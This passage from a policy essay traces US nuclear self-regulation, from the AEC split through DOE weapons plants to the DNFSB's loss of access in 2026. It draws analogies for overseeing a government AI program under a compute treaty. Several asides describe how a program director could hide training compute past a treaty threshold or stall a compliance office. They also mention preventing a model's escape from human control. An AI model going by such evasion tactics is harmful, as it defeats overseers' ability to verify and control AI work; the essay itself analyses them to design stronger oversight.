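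The research office accounted for much of the growth in the regulator's total budget, which was due to rise from about $68 million in fiscal 1974 to about $140 million in 1975, including $53 million for safety research. Even so, ERDA had about thirty times as much money, $4.2 billion, and 7,124 employees to the NRC's 1,900, according to a budget office memorandum in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). ERDA, the developer, also kept the national laboratories, so the NRC would often have to commission its experiments from them.

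The NRC had only narrow power over the government's own facilities. The 1954 law had exempted plants that contractors ran for the AEC from licensing, and the 1974 Act kept that exemption except for the facilities listed in the section now in the U.S. Code as *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*.

| Facility | Who ran it from 1975 | Did it need an NRC license? |
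|---|---|---|
| Commercial power reactors | Mostly private utilities | Yes |
| New demonstration reactors, including breeders, that supplied a utility or tested a design for commercial use | ERDA or its partners | Yes |
| Stores built for the long-term keeping of high-level radioactive waste | ERDA | Yes, unless used for research |
| Research and test reactors | ERDA | No |
| Weapons plants, and the reactors that made plutonium for them | ERDA's contractors | No |

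Congress later added another exception, for government plants that make mixed plutonium and uranium fuel for licensed commercial reactors (FindLaw's text of the same section). Most of the exceptions cover government work that overlaps with the commercial industry. The Senate committee wanted the NRC to see new commercial technology early, partly to speed up later licensing.

### Energy crisis or conflict of interest

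The energy crisis did at least as much as concern about the commission's conflict of interest to get the law passed. The Senate committee put consolidating energy research first and described separating the regulator from the promoter as an "additional purpose". Nixon wanted a licensing agency with a single task partly because he expected it to approve plants faster, while environmental groups could support the same bill because they wanted a stricter regulator.

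Congress created two agencies because of criticism of the AEC's dual role, but it acted in 1974 because of the energy crisis. The same criticism had led only to partial fixes since 1956. Nixon's first reorganization plan, in 1971, would have left the AEC's operations intact. He proposed the split in June 1973, when he was already worried about energy shortages but four months before the Arab oil embargo. In November, during the embargo, he asked Congress to consider the energy agency separately from his larger and more controversial plans, and Congress passed the law within a year.

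Reformers of a government AI program might face the same long wait. The Joint Committee was often angry with the AEC, but it also wanted reactors built quickly and complained about licensing delays. Legislative oversight is a poor substitute for a separate regulator when the legislature is eager to win a race.

### Was the split a mistake?

Some supporters of nuclear power think Congress broke a system that worked. Jack Devanney, who writes about the economics of nuclear power, argues that the AEC's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. An agency responsible for both power and safety has to weigh one against the other, while a regulator told to consider only safety can ignore the consequences of not building a plant, including the harm from coal burned in its place. Devanney recalls an Indonesian nuclear regulator who told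 him that the problems of coal were not his concern. He expects a safety-only regulator with the final say to produce stagnation, and he cites the United States, France and Japan. The pro-nuclear site Atomic Insights notes that many observers treat the end of the AEC as a turning point for the industry.

He is right about the incentive, since the public will blame a safety regulator for an accident but seldom for a reactor that never opened. His examples are less convincing. By his own account, France made its regulator fully independent only in 2006, after it had largely finished replacing fossil fuels in its power supply, so independence cannot explain why construction had slowed before then. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for energy supply until the Fukushima accident of 2011. Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident, and an inquiry appointed by parliament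 blamed the disaster on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Japan lost far more output under the combined system than it would have under a cautious regulator.

In the United States, delays began under the AEC. The average wait for a construction permit grew from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, as the number of cases rose much faster than the staff. Gross cites a survey of 28 plants due to open in 1973, which attributed 84 months of delay to poor labor productivity, 68 to late equipment and only nine to legal challenges. These delays show that an agency with a stake in output could not guarantee speed, though they don't rule out that the NRC was sometimes too cautious afterwards.

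Congress can also correct excessive caution without giving the regulator a stake in the product. In 2024 it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power. The NRC (2014) says the 1974 split made oversight of the industry credible. The agency is hardly neutral, but the AEC's last years support its claim, since the AEC got little credit for the strict requirements it imposed over the industry's objections.

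Devanney's objection has less force for a treaty. A safety regulator has to decide how much risk to accept, so it needs to know the benefits. An official who checks whether a training run passed 10^26 operations doesn't have to weigh risks against benefits, because the two states did that when they chose the number. The benefits of a faster program would only tempt him to misread the count.

### What the precedent leaves out

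The split responded to distrust among the AEC's American critics, who could attend hearings, demand documents, sue in federal court and vote. A rival state can do none of these things. Congress also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the task of keeping the public safe from reactors, not of certifying to a foreign government that the United States was keeping a promise. Separating the NRC from the developer did not put it beyond the reach of the president, who dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025.

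The AEC split differs most from the AI case in ownership. Most of the reactors that the NRC licensed belonged to private utilities, so Congress had mainly separated a regulator from a promoter. Where the government owned the plants and wanted their product for national security, Congress left the developer in charge of safety. A national AI program would look much more like those plants than like a private utility. The plants were also a major exception, since military work accounted for $1.5 billion of the AEC's planned $3.8 billion budget for 1975. The Department of Energy (2025) quotes its chief historian as saying that the legacy of nuclear weapons has recently taken more than two thirds of the department's budget.

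The Senate committee knew that the NRC would have no licensing power over ERDA's noncommercial nuclear work. It wrote that this made it especially important for ERDA's assistant administrator for environment and safety to inspect and audit the whole agency, including its weapons facilities. The assistant administrator would report to the administrator who ran those facilities.

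## How US nuclear weapons plants went on regulating themselves

ERDA's assistant administrator for environment and safety was poorly placed to police the weapons plants, because his office mostly supported the managers who ran them. The Department of Energy (DOE) kept this system of self-regulation when it replaced ERDA. The same department set production goals for nuclear weapons, wrote the plants' safety rules and judged whether the plants followed them.

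### Safety orders and the companies that received them

DOE issued its safety rules as internal orders and wrote them into its contracts with the companies that ran the plants. It could change an order without consulting anyone outside, whereas the NRC had to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments. Contractors tended to treat the orders as goals to reach over time, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the advisory board of that name commissioned from the Library of Congress. DOE could in theory cancel the contract of a company that ignored the orders, but it depended on that company for its weapons materials. It also had too few qualified people to check whether contractors complied. In 1987 a National Research Council panel concluded that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to spot safety problems and propose remedies.

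The contractors had little money at stake if something went wrong. At Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, the operator's profit depended on DOE's subjective ratings of its performance, and DOE shielded it from most financial risks, according to *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003). Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government would also pay the damages if a contractor caused a nuclear accident. Few companies would have taken on the work without this indemnity, but it weakened one of the ordinary reasons for a company to be careful. When neighbors of the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio sued its former operator, the government paid the $78 million settlement in 1989.

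### Where a warning could stop

A worker who noticed a leak would tell a foreman, who might tell the plant's managers. They answered to a local DOE office, which answered to a regional office, which answered to the officials in Washington responsible for delivering weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993) recounts grand jury testimony about how this worked at the Rocky Flats plant, where the operator, Rockwell, mixed waste sludge with cement to make blocks called pondcrete. One worker had regularly warned his foreman that blocks were leaking, and the foreman told him to cap the soft ones with concrete to fool inspectors. A DOE inspector reported the leaks, and he testified that the plant's manager then built a fence to keep him away from the blocks. Prosecutors concluded that DOE's local office "identified with rather than regulated Rockwell".

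Warnings that reached Washington could still be ignored. An internal review in 1985 called DOE's safety and environmental work "a disgrace" and found that senior managers ignored the staff responsible for it unless a crisis developed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said safety would lose as long as one department had to choose between spending on repairs and spending on output. In 21 reports to Congress on the weapons plants between 1979 and 1987, the GAO consistently stressed the need for more independent oversight.

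Production pressure rose just as these weaknesses became visible. President Carter's last defense budget began a weapons buildup that Reagan continued, and the plants put off maintenance to keep up. From 1979 to 1986, four reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. DOE began to reduce the power levels only in late 1986, after the National Research Council panel and a Senate committee had taken an interest.

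After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island civilian power plant in March 1979, the NRC stationed inspectors at every licensed site and demanded better training and emergency planning. In 1981 a committee led by John Crawford, a DOE official, told the secretary of energy that the department had made only isolated corrections at its own reactors and lagged behind industry in its requirements for training operators. External regulation had not prevented the accident, as the NRC had licensed the plant. But this rough comparison suggests that the NRC, which had to answer to an angry public, learned more from the accident than DOE did.

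### What came to light in the 1980s

| Site and product | What came to light | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee: weapon parts | The plant had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury | DOE released the records in 1983, after a request from a local newspaper |
| Fernald, Ohio: uranium metal | Over 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into a river valley in three decades, and records could not account for another 337 tons of a uranium compound | DOE admitted a release of uranium dust in 1984; Senator John Glenn held hearings from 1985 |
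| Hanford, Washington: plutonium | The site had released radioactive iodine in its early years, and its waste tanks might build up explosive hydrogen | DOE released 19,000 pages of records in 1986, under pressure from residents and reporters; an aide to Glenn raised the danger in the tanks |
| Savannah River, South Carolina: plutonium and tritium | A 1985 memo by the operator, Du Pont, listed 30 serious reactor accidents | A congressional hearing in September 1988, then the *New York Times* |
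| Rocky Flats, Colorado: plutonium cores | Rockwell had stored and discharged hazardous waste illegally | Workers, and an FBI search in 1989 |

DOE itself released some of the most damaging records, particularly after John Herrington became secretary in 1985 and adopted a more open policy. But it usually did so after outsiders had begun asking, and it had kept silent for decades before that. In 1948 a panel of advisers had warned the AEC that its waste disposal methods, if continued for decades, would present "the gravest of problems".

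*Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counted almost 4,000 places at 14 facilities where waste might have escaped. DOE estimated that it had buried 2.5 million cubic meters of low-level radioactive waste and 0.2 million cubic meters of waste containing plutonium and similar elements. Later estimates of the cleanup cost went as high as $1 trillion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995). The Office of Technology Assessment found that the available evidence could neither show nor rule out harm to the health of people living nearby, partly because nobody had investigated properly.

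Besides self-regulation, the same study blamed the urgency of the arms race, ignorance about contamination, and manufacturing processes that inevitably produced waste. Private factories had polluted the ground in similar ways. Self-regulation let the damage at the weapons plants continue for longer, because the people who could see it worked for the department that would have had to slow production to stop it.

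### The reviews after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Energy Secretary John Herrington then asked the National Research Council to examine the Department of Energy's production reactors, which made plutonium and tritium for warheads. Its panel reported in October 1987 that the reactors suffered from "acute aging", though they did not share the Chernobyl reactor's instability. The department did not know how they would behave in some severe accidents that civilian plants had to withstand. The panel also suspected cracks in reactors at Savannah River.

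Herrington set up a separate panel on Hanford's N-reactor, which used graphite, like the Chernobyl reactor. DOE had shut it down for safety work in January 1987, and it never produced plutonium again. Decades of putting production ahead of safety had left all the major production facilities idle for safety reasons by late 1989. This alarmed the armed forces because Savannah River was the only source of tritium, which boosts the explosive power of warheads and decays by half about every 12 years.

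James Watkins, a retired admiral who became energy secretary in 1989, described the old approach as "trust the contractors". He placed resident safety inspectors at major sites, sent teams to examine the plants and created a nuclear safety office that reported directly to him. He also postponed a reactor restart at Savannah River despite the worries about the tritium supply. These changes show that a determined secretary can improve self-regulation, but a later secretary could reverse them.

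### The search of Rocky Flats

On June 6, 1989, an FBI agent arrived at Rocky Flats for what the staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism, Young (2026) recounts in *Fifty for 150*. Dozens of investigators from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were waiting to search the plant. They took 135 boxes of records from the plant and another 49 from DOE's Albuquerque office, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. Two workers who talked to the FBI later sued Rockwell and its successor, alleging that people at the plant had deliberately contaminated them in revenge, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

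In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million, which prosecutors called a record fine for hazardous waste offenses. The fine was $4 million less than the company had earned by running the plant from 1987 to 1989, while it was breaking the law, according to a congressional report described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*.

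Prosecutors charged no individuals. The grand jurors had wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from DOE, and they wrote their own report, which the judge at first sealed as legally inadequate. The prosecutors said they had charged the most serious crimes they could readily prove. But they brought no charge over hazardous waste burned in one of the plant's incinerators, because DOE had "endorsed and directed" the practice. Their lead lawyer, Ken Fimberg, asked a congressional committee, "How do you indict a culture?" Howard Wolpe, the committee's chairman, replied that by this reasoning nobody could hold a government agency to account.

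The case is still evidence that one part of a government can investigate another. The FBI, which answers to the president just as DOE does, spent two years on the inquiry and searched DOE's offices. But prosecutors charged only the contractor. In State A, an engineer who hid the extra computing operations could go to prison, while the official who had asked for the longer training run might be able to say that the run was government policy.

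### Remedies that left nuclear safety with DOE

Courts ended part of this self-regulation by applying the environmental laws of the 1970s to the plants. DOE maintained that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from those laws. An environmental group sued over the mercury at Y-12, and on April 13, 1984, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the national hazardous waste law applied to the plant. He waived damages because of the plant's defense work. In 1986 Congress confirmed that the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of badly polluted land, covered federal sites. The next year DOE conceded that the EPA could regulate the chemical part of waste that was both toxic and radioactive.

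These rulings did not settle whether a state could punish the federal government. Ohio sued DOE over Fernald, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws. That October, Congress changed the hazardous waste law with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which exposed federal agencies to the same fines as private companies but gave DOE a three-year grace period for storing mixed waste. The Los Angeles Times explained that there was no lawful way to treat or store the mixed waste from plants such as Rocky Flats, so regulators had been letting violations continue under negotiated agreements.

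The 1988 amendments to the Price-Anderson Act made contractors liable to civil and criminal penalties for breaking the Department of Energy's (DOE's) nuclear safety rules, though contractors kept their indemnity. DOE published its enforcement procedures in 1993 but did not begin enforcing the rules until 1995, according to its *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Framework* (2010). DOE can also penalize a contractor that retaliates against a worker for raising a nuclear safety concern. The amendments let DOE punish a contractor without canceling its contract, and a national AI program that relied on companies could copy this approach. But DOE still writes the rules, investigates violations and sets the fines, and the law includes no fine for DOE itself.

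In 1987 Congress considered a bill that would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. The NRC objected that it lacked the resources, had no experience of weapons production, and wanted to keep civilian and military uses of atomic energy separate. Congress chose an advisory board instead.

### Why the Navy's reactors are different

Self-regulation alone may not explain the weapons plants' failures, because Naval Reactors also regulates itself and has a strong safety record. This joint Navy and DOE office designs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, oversees their operation and sets its own safety rules. The Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a reported reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, but investigators did not find that a reactor accident had sunk either one. In 1991 the GAO, which had criticized DOE for a decade, reported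 finding no significant deficiencies at the program's land sites. The NRC copied many of the Navy's practices after Three Mile Island.

Observers usually credit the program's founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who closely directed contractors and insisted on training and strict adherence to procedures. Everyone knew that he was accountable for the reactors, whereas at the weapons plants a manager could blame the contractor and the contractor could blame DOE's orders. A government could easily adopt this part of the model by naming one official who must sign the treaty certificate and answer for it personally. That would encourage the official to look for violations, but it would also give him a strong reason not to admit one that happened under him.

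Rickover ran the program for more than thirty years, and his successors serve eight-year terms, while DOE had four secretaries between October 1977 and January 1985. A chief who expects to still be in charge when a neglected part fails has less reason to put off replacing it. Congress could give the head of an AI program a long term too, but the benefit would be smaller if the contest with a rival seemed likely to end in two or three years.

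Technical depth is probably the part of Rickover's naval reactor program that would carry over best to AI. His engineers knew enough to challenge their contractors, which the National Research Council panel found DOE's staff could not do. An AI program would have to hire people who could read a training log and notice if a tenth of the chips were missing. Their job would be harder than that of naval engineers, who refine a few reactor designs over decades, because AI training methods change within months.

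The crews' exposure to the risk is the least convincing explanation. American sailors live close to their reactors, but Soviet sailors did too, and eight crew members of the submarine K-19 died within weeks of a reactor accident in 1961. In 2007 US Navy inspectors found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped chemical checks on their own reactor's coolant and falsified the records. The program also gets some outside scrutiny, since the NRC and its expert committee review new reactor designs.

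Rickover also had an advantage missing from these explanations, which was that safety served his mission. After a serious accident, the Navy would have lost a ship, foreign ports would have closed to the rest of the fleet, and the program might have ended. Y-12 could spill mercury for years and still deliver its parts on time. State A's program would resemble the Navy's when it came to preventing the theft of a model or its escape from human control. Its director would have good reasons of his own to prevent both, and a well-run program might regulate itself tolerably well on them. The program would be more like Y-12 when it came to reporting a training run that had passed 10^26 operations. The director would have no such reason to report it, because the extra operations would have given him a better model.

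## An outside board that can advise but not order

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board) to oversee the weapons plants from outside DOE. Its oversight is advisory, so it can investigate and make recommendations but cannot order DOE to follow them. DOE mostly cooperated with the Board for three decades, then began refusing it information in 2026. The Board's history shows what an overseer without enforcement powers can do when a department cooperates and when it does not.

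### Why Congress chose an adviser

By May 1987 even DOE accepted that a permanent outside body should watch its plants. Congress argued over how much power to give it, as Offenhauer recounts. Besides the bill to bring in the NRC, Representative Norman Dicks proposed a single administrator who could suspend work at a plant and limit its radioactive emissions. Senator John Glenn proposed a board of experts that could only make recommendations.

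Supporters of a stronger body pointed out that the department and its predecessors had always had advisers. In the late 1950s an expert committee called a containment dome "essential" for Hanford's N-reactor, but the reactor never got one. A 1966 report that urged major safety reforms stayed secret for 21 years.

Opponents feared that a regulator would stop production. They warned that closing Savannah River's reactors for safety reasons would cut off the tritium for warheads and could amount to "unilateral disarmament". They also argued that a safety board did not need the same powers as the EPA and the states, which already policed pollution, the worst part of the plants' record. Joseph Salgado, DOE's under secretary, maintained that publicity would make enforcement powers unnecessary. Earlier secretaries could ignore their advisers because few outsiders knew what the advice was, but a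 secretary who had to answer public advice by a deadline would take it seriously.

DOE also needed the Board because it wanted a great deal of money to rebuild the plants, and Congress was unlikely to provide it while the public distrusted the department. A board strong enough to reassure people but too weak to overrule the secretary served DOE best. A government that sets up a compliance body to satisfy a treaty partner will be tempted to design it the same way.

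### The Board's powers and its record

The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the DNFSB. The Board covers ten active sites and keeps resident inspectors at some of them. It does not cover the Navy's reactors, the transport of weapons and nuclear material, or the safety of the weapons themselves.

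The Board does most of its work informally. Its staff read documents, visit plants, sit in on meetings and raise problems with the people who can fix them. For larger problems, the Board can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, or require DOE to report on a subject by a certain date.

The Board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation. In making one, the Board must consider the risk and whether a remedy is technically and economically feasible. It publishes the recommendation, and the secretary of energy must say in writing, normally within 45 days, whether DOE accepts it. If the secretary accepts, he or she must produce a plan to carry it out. If the secretary rejects it, the Board can repeat the recommendation, but the secretary makes the final decision.

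In the Board's first two decades, secretaries accepted every formal recommendation and drew up a plan for each. That is an impressive record for a body with no power to compel, and it supports Salgado's argument about publicity. But it may overstate the Board's influence, because members can avoid recommending what they know a secretary will refuse, which would also produce a perfect acceptance rate.

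In a more recent case, DOE rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which addressed the tritium plants at Savannah River, where a severe accident such as a fire after an earthquake could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. In October 2023 the Board instead required a yearly report and briefing on the improvements DOE was making on its own. The Board told Congress in July 2026 that DOE had not delivered the installment due on April 4 (DNFSB, 2026).

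DOE also may not act on a recommendation it has accepted. Recommendation 2020-1 concerned gaps and ambiguities in DOE's own nuclear safety rules. In its implementation plan, DOE promised a new safety order by December 27, 2024, and it later moved the date to March 31, 2025. In May 2025 it told the Board that it could not estimate a completion date for the order or for two related standards. Patricia Lee (2026), the Board's one remaining member, reported to Congress that DOE had still not delivered them as of January 2026.

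### The attempt to bring in a regulator

In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary tried to replace this arrangement with external regulation, meaning binding rules enforced by an agency that does not run the plants. In 1995 she appointed an advisory committee led by John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency. That December the committee recommended that either the NRC or a restructured DNFSB regulate safety at essentially all of DOE's nuclear facilities. O'Leary chose the NRC a year later and proposed to phase in the change over about ten years.

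Her successor, Federico Peña, agreed with the NRC to try the idea out first. NRC staff carried out simulated regulation at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. They concluded that the NRC could regulate such facilities largely under its existing rules and without major changes to the buildings. Based on the same pilots, DOE doubted that the benefits would justify the costs, and Bill Richardson, the next secretary, dropped the plan in 1999.

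None of the three pilot facilities made weapons, so the NRC's findings provide little evidence about the plants where safety and production conflicted most sharply. In a 1998 report to Congress, the Board opposed handing those plants to an outside regulator, arguing that the resulting delays to defense work would harm national security. Delay was a fair concern, since NRC licensing brings hearings and lawsuits, but the Board was also judging a proposal that might have abolished it. The department that would have been regulated decided to drop external regulation, and Congress did not overrule it.

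### How Britain licenses its weapons sites

Britain, unlike the United States, lets an outside nuclear safety regulator give orders to its nuclear weapons sites. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains British nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. Since 1997, both sites have needed licenses from the civilian regulator that also licenses power stations, now called the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The regulator attaches conditions to each license, and it can halt an activity, serve enforcement notices and prosecute. In 2018 it prosecuted AWE over an electrical near miss, and a court fined AWE £1 million.

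A private consortium ran AWE when licensing began, so the arrangement looked like ordinary regulation of a company. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence took AWE back into full public ownership, and the sites stayed under license. A government can therefore own a weapons plant and still submit it to a regulator that can stop its work.

The civilian regulator may not examine the design of the warheads. The ministry's own Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator covers that, along with the design of submarine reactors. British officials have in effect given the buildings and processes to a civilian agency and left the ministry to regulate the most secret part itself.

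The British case weakens the claim that a regulator would disarm the country, since Britain has kept a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol throughout the period of licensing. It is less reassuring about how regulation would work in a race, because Britain maintains a small stockpile and has not had to increase production as fast as American officials demanded in the 1980s. Its ministers have therefore had less reason to resent a regulator's delays.

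The British split might suit an AI treaty better than it suits weapons safety. An inspector can count the operations in a training run without learning the methods that made the model good, but a safety inspector who knows nothing about a warhead's design may miss a hazard in handling it.

### The order of 2018

In the United States, the first serious dispute over the Board's access began in May 2018, when DOE issued Order 140.1 to govern its staff's dealings with the Board. It replaced a manual whose first version the two agencies had developed together in 1996. DOE wrote the order without the Board and showed its chairman a draft less than three weeks before issuing it, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020).

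DOE gave several reasons. The deputy secretary, Dan Brouillette, said the old manual had blurred the roles of the department, which owned and regulated the plants, and the Board, which advised it. In 2017 the directors of DOE's laboratories had complained that the department was letting the Board become its regulator in practice, even at facilities with no defense work. Officials also hoped to save money and make the laboratories more efficient.

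GAO found that the order claimed powers the law had not given DOE:

- The law promised the Board access to whatever it "considers necessary". The order dropped those words, which left DOE to decide what was necessary.
- It let DOE withhold drafts and other records of decisions not yet made.
- It exempted facilities where an accident would have only local consequences.
- It defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which removed the plants' own workers from the Board's concern. Yet since 1990 DOE had accepted at least seven Board recommendations on worker safety.

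The dispute reduced the Board's access. Its staff had been observing meetings at the Pantex plant in Texas in which experts judge the safety of work on nuclear explosives. In 2018 an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, told them they could no longer attend the experts' deliberations.

Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, amending the law to include workers explicitly and to narrow the secretary's grounds for refusing access. It also barred the Board from publishing deliberative material that the law protects, which would have made no sense if DOE could withhold such material from the Board. DOE issued a revised order in June 2020. GAO thought the new text could still cause disputes and urged the two agencies to write down a common understanding.

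In February 2022, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk and the Board's chair, Joyce Connery, signed a memorandum of understanding. ExchangeMonitor's *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB fact finding* reported that DOE was to cooperate fully and refuse access only in limited cases, such as when a member of the Board's staff lacked a security clearance. A 19-page supplement followed in June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE, DNFSB nail down details of board oversight* (2022).

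By then a statute, an auditor's report and a signed agreement supported the Board, but their effect depended on DOE's willingness to follow them.

### Empty seats

The Board was also losing members. It had already lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs for formal decisions, and regained it in July 2024, when the Senate confirmed Patricia Lee by 54 votes to 41 (ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB welcomes Lee confirmation, reaching quorum again* (2024)). From early 2025 only Lee and the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, remained. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a coalition of groups that campaign on the weapons sites, explained that the two members could still act because of a temporary legal quorum that lasted one year.

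Summers's term ended on October 18, 2025, leaving Lee as the only member. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the Board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees. Without a quorum, the Board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. To preserve what powers he could, Summers delegated some of his authority before he left, including the power to require reports from DOE. The DNFSB (2025) informed Energy Secretary Chris Wright of the delegation.

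A president can therefore weaken such a body by leaving vacancies unfilled, which attracts less attention than dismissing members and needs no legal justification. The Board's fixed terms, meant to protect its members from pressure, also made the date of its collapse predictable.

### The memorandum of March 2026

Lee reported to Congress on January 6, 2026, that the secretary had not formally denied the Board anything. But because of delays, the Board had already missed one important review. NNSA was planning fire protection for an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists test plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA's own experts had concluded that there was no technical justification for exempting the laboratory from certain fire and life-safety requirements. The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the plan, but while they waited,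 NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption.

On March 10, 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent DOE's field managers a memorandum on dealing with the Board. The DNFSB (2026) attached the full text to a letter of protest to Wright in April. The officials wrote that field offices had complained that Board staff asked for more than the law allowed. They stressed that the Board was "not a regulatory body" and that DOE had its own duty to protect safety and security, as well as the executive privileges of the president and the secretary.

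The memorandum then told staff not to give the Board any drafts of safety standards or records of deliberations. It said the Board had no authority over non-nuclear or non-defense facilities and generally none over the safety of weapons. Anyone who thought a request might exceed that authority was to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers.

The Board is indeed only an adviser, and the law does exclude the safety of atomic weapons from its functions. But the next sentence of the law, which the memorandum left out, gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. DOE was also reviving arguments that GAO had rejected in 2020 and that Congress had legislated against. The Board's acting general counsel sent these objections to the lawyers at DOE and NNSA on March 18. They had not replied by the end of April.

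The ban on drafts harms an adviser more than it would a regulator, who can wait for a finished rule and reject it. An adviser has the most influence before officials commit themselves, and one who sees only finished rules must persuade those officials to admit a mistake. DOE was rewriting its basic nuclear safety rules at the time.

By the end of June, DOE had explicitly refused eight of the Board's requests. The reasons in the table come from the Board's July report.

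| What the Board wanted | DOE's response |
|---|---|
| To join a regular call about safety and operations at all NNSA sites | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors; the Board got the slides |
| Reports from safety and operations managers in Nevada | Supplied with material on other kinds of facility blacked out |
| Schedules for safety analyses in Nevada | Supplied with similar redactions |
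| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant | They contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information |
| To observe meetings on which buildings and equipment to upgrade | They were pre-decisional and mostly about other kinds of facility |
| The technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | They were for internal purposes only |
| To observe meetings that plan plutonium experiments in Nevada | An internal review had decided against it |
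| The schedules for those experiments | They went beyond the Board's mission |

The Board's staff had received or attended most of these for years. Few would have revealed a danger on their own, but from all of them the staff could learn what was about to happen at each site and therefore what to ask about. Without a schedule of plutonium experiments, for example, an inspector may learn of a hazardous one only afterwards.

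Unanswered requests did as much damage as refusals. The July report listed nine overdue staff requests, though two were already moot. One of the nine concerned electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. NNSA attended two meetings about the testers, then paused its cooperation on March 11 while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject. It had not announced a decision by July, and the Board could not complete its review. Some career officials at DOE had argued that the department need not answer certain requests because the Board lacked a quorum. The Board replied that the duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum.

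State A's compliance office would face an equivalent problem if a program director decided which records concern the treaty. Suppose the office asks for records of the discussions that led engineers to extend the training run past 10^26 operations. Without lying, the director could call them deliberative, promise to consider the request, and let the deadline for the yearly certificate pass.

### After the July report

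On November 23, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, complained in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a notice for a November 12 briefing, that the White House had not nominated enough Board members. The association also believes that the DOE's Project Velocity initiative is meant to weaken safety rules as weapons production increases.

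On September 16, a bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature voted unanimously to send letters to Wright and President Trump. The committee called the obstruction of the Board and DOE's loosening of safety rules an "urgent threat" to workers, communities and national security, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

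The Board meanwhile continued to publish the safety problems it could see. In the summer it told Congress about a June fire at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in a glove box, a sealed case in which workers handle plutonium. It was the fourth such preventable fire since 2023, and federal officials said that most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have (Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). In September the Board's staff described two narrowly avoided accidents in August at an underground waste store in the same state (ExchangeMonitor (2026), in *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says*).

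### Which powers survived

The Board kept the powers it could use on its own. Its staff could still write reports on the sites, and its last member could still send letters to Congress. Both could continue after the Board lost its quorum because Summers had delegated authority beforehand.

The Board's powers were less effective when they depended on DOE to act. The Board could set a deadline for a report, but in the first half of 2026 DOE met only three such requirements and delivered none of the outstanding work it had promised in response to formal recommendations. The Board also failed to get the "prompt and unfettered" access the law required, because the law set no penalty for a manager who withheld a document. Managers had written instructions from their superiors to withhold information, and the Board had no comparable power over them.

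The Board's one apparent power to compel is the subpoena, which a court can enforce, but the Board mentioned no subpoena in its April letter or its July report. Using one against DOE would have been awkward even with a full Board, because both agencies belong to the executive branch. The administration that was refusing the information would have had a large say in whether government lawyers sought its release in court.

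Salgado was right that publicity can persuade a secretary who cares about public trust. In the late 1980s DOE needed that trust to restart its plants and pay for new ones. By 2026 the plants were running, and the department had orders to produce more. Its leaders could leave a letter from the Board unanswered for months without losing anything they needed.

One safeguard did work as Congress intended. The law requires the Board to tell Congress every six months which of its requests the secretary has denied, so DOE could not cut off information quietly. Anyone, including a foreign government, can read the eight refusals and the reasons for them. With a similar reporting duty, State B would learn when State A's compliance office had lost access to the program and would know to stop relying on the office's certificates.

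## How governments judge their own arms control compliance

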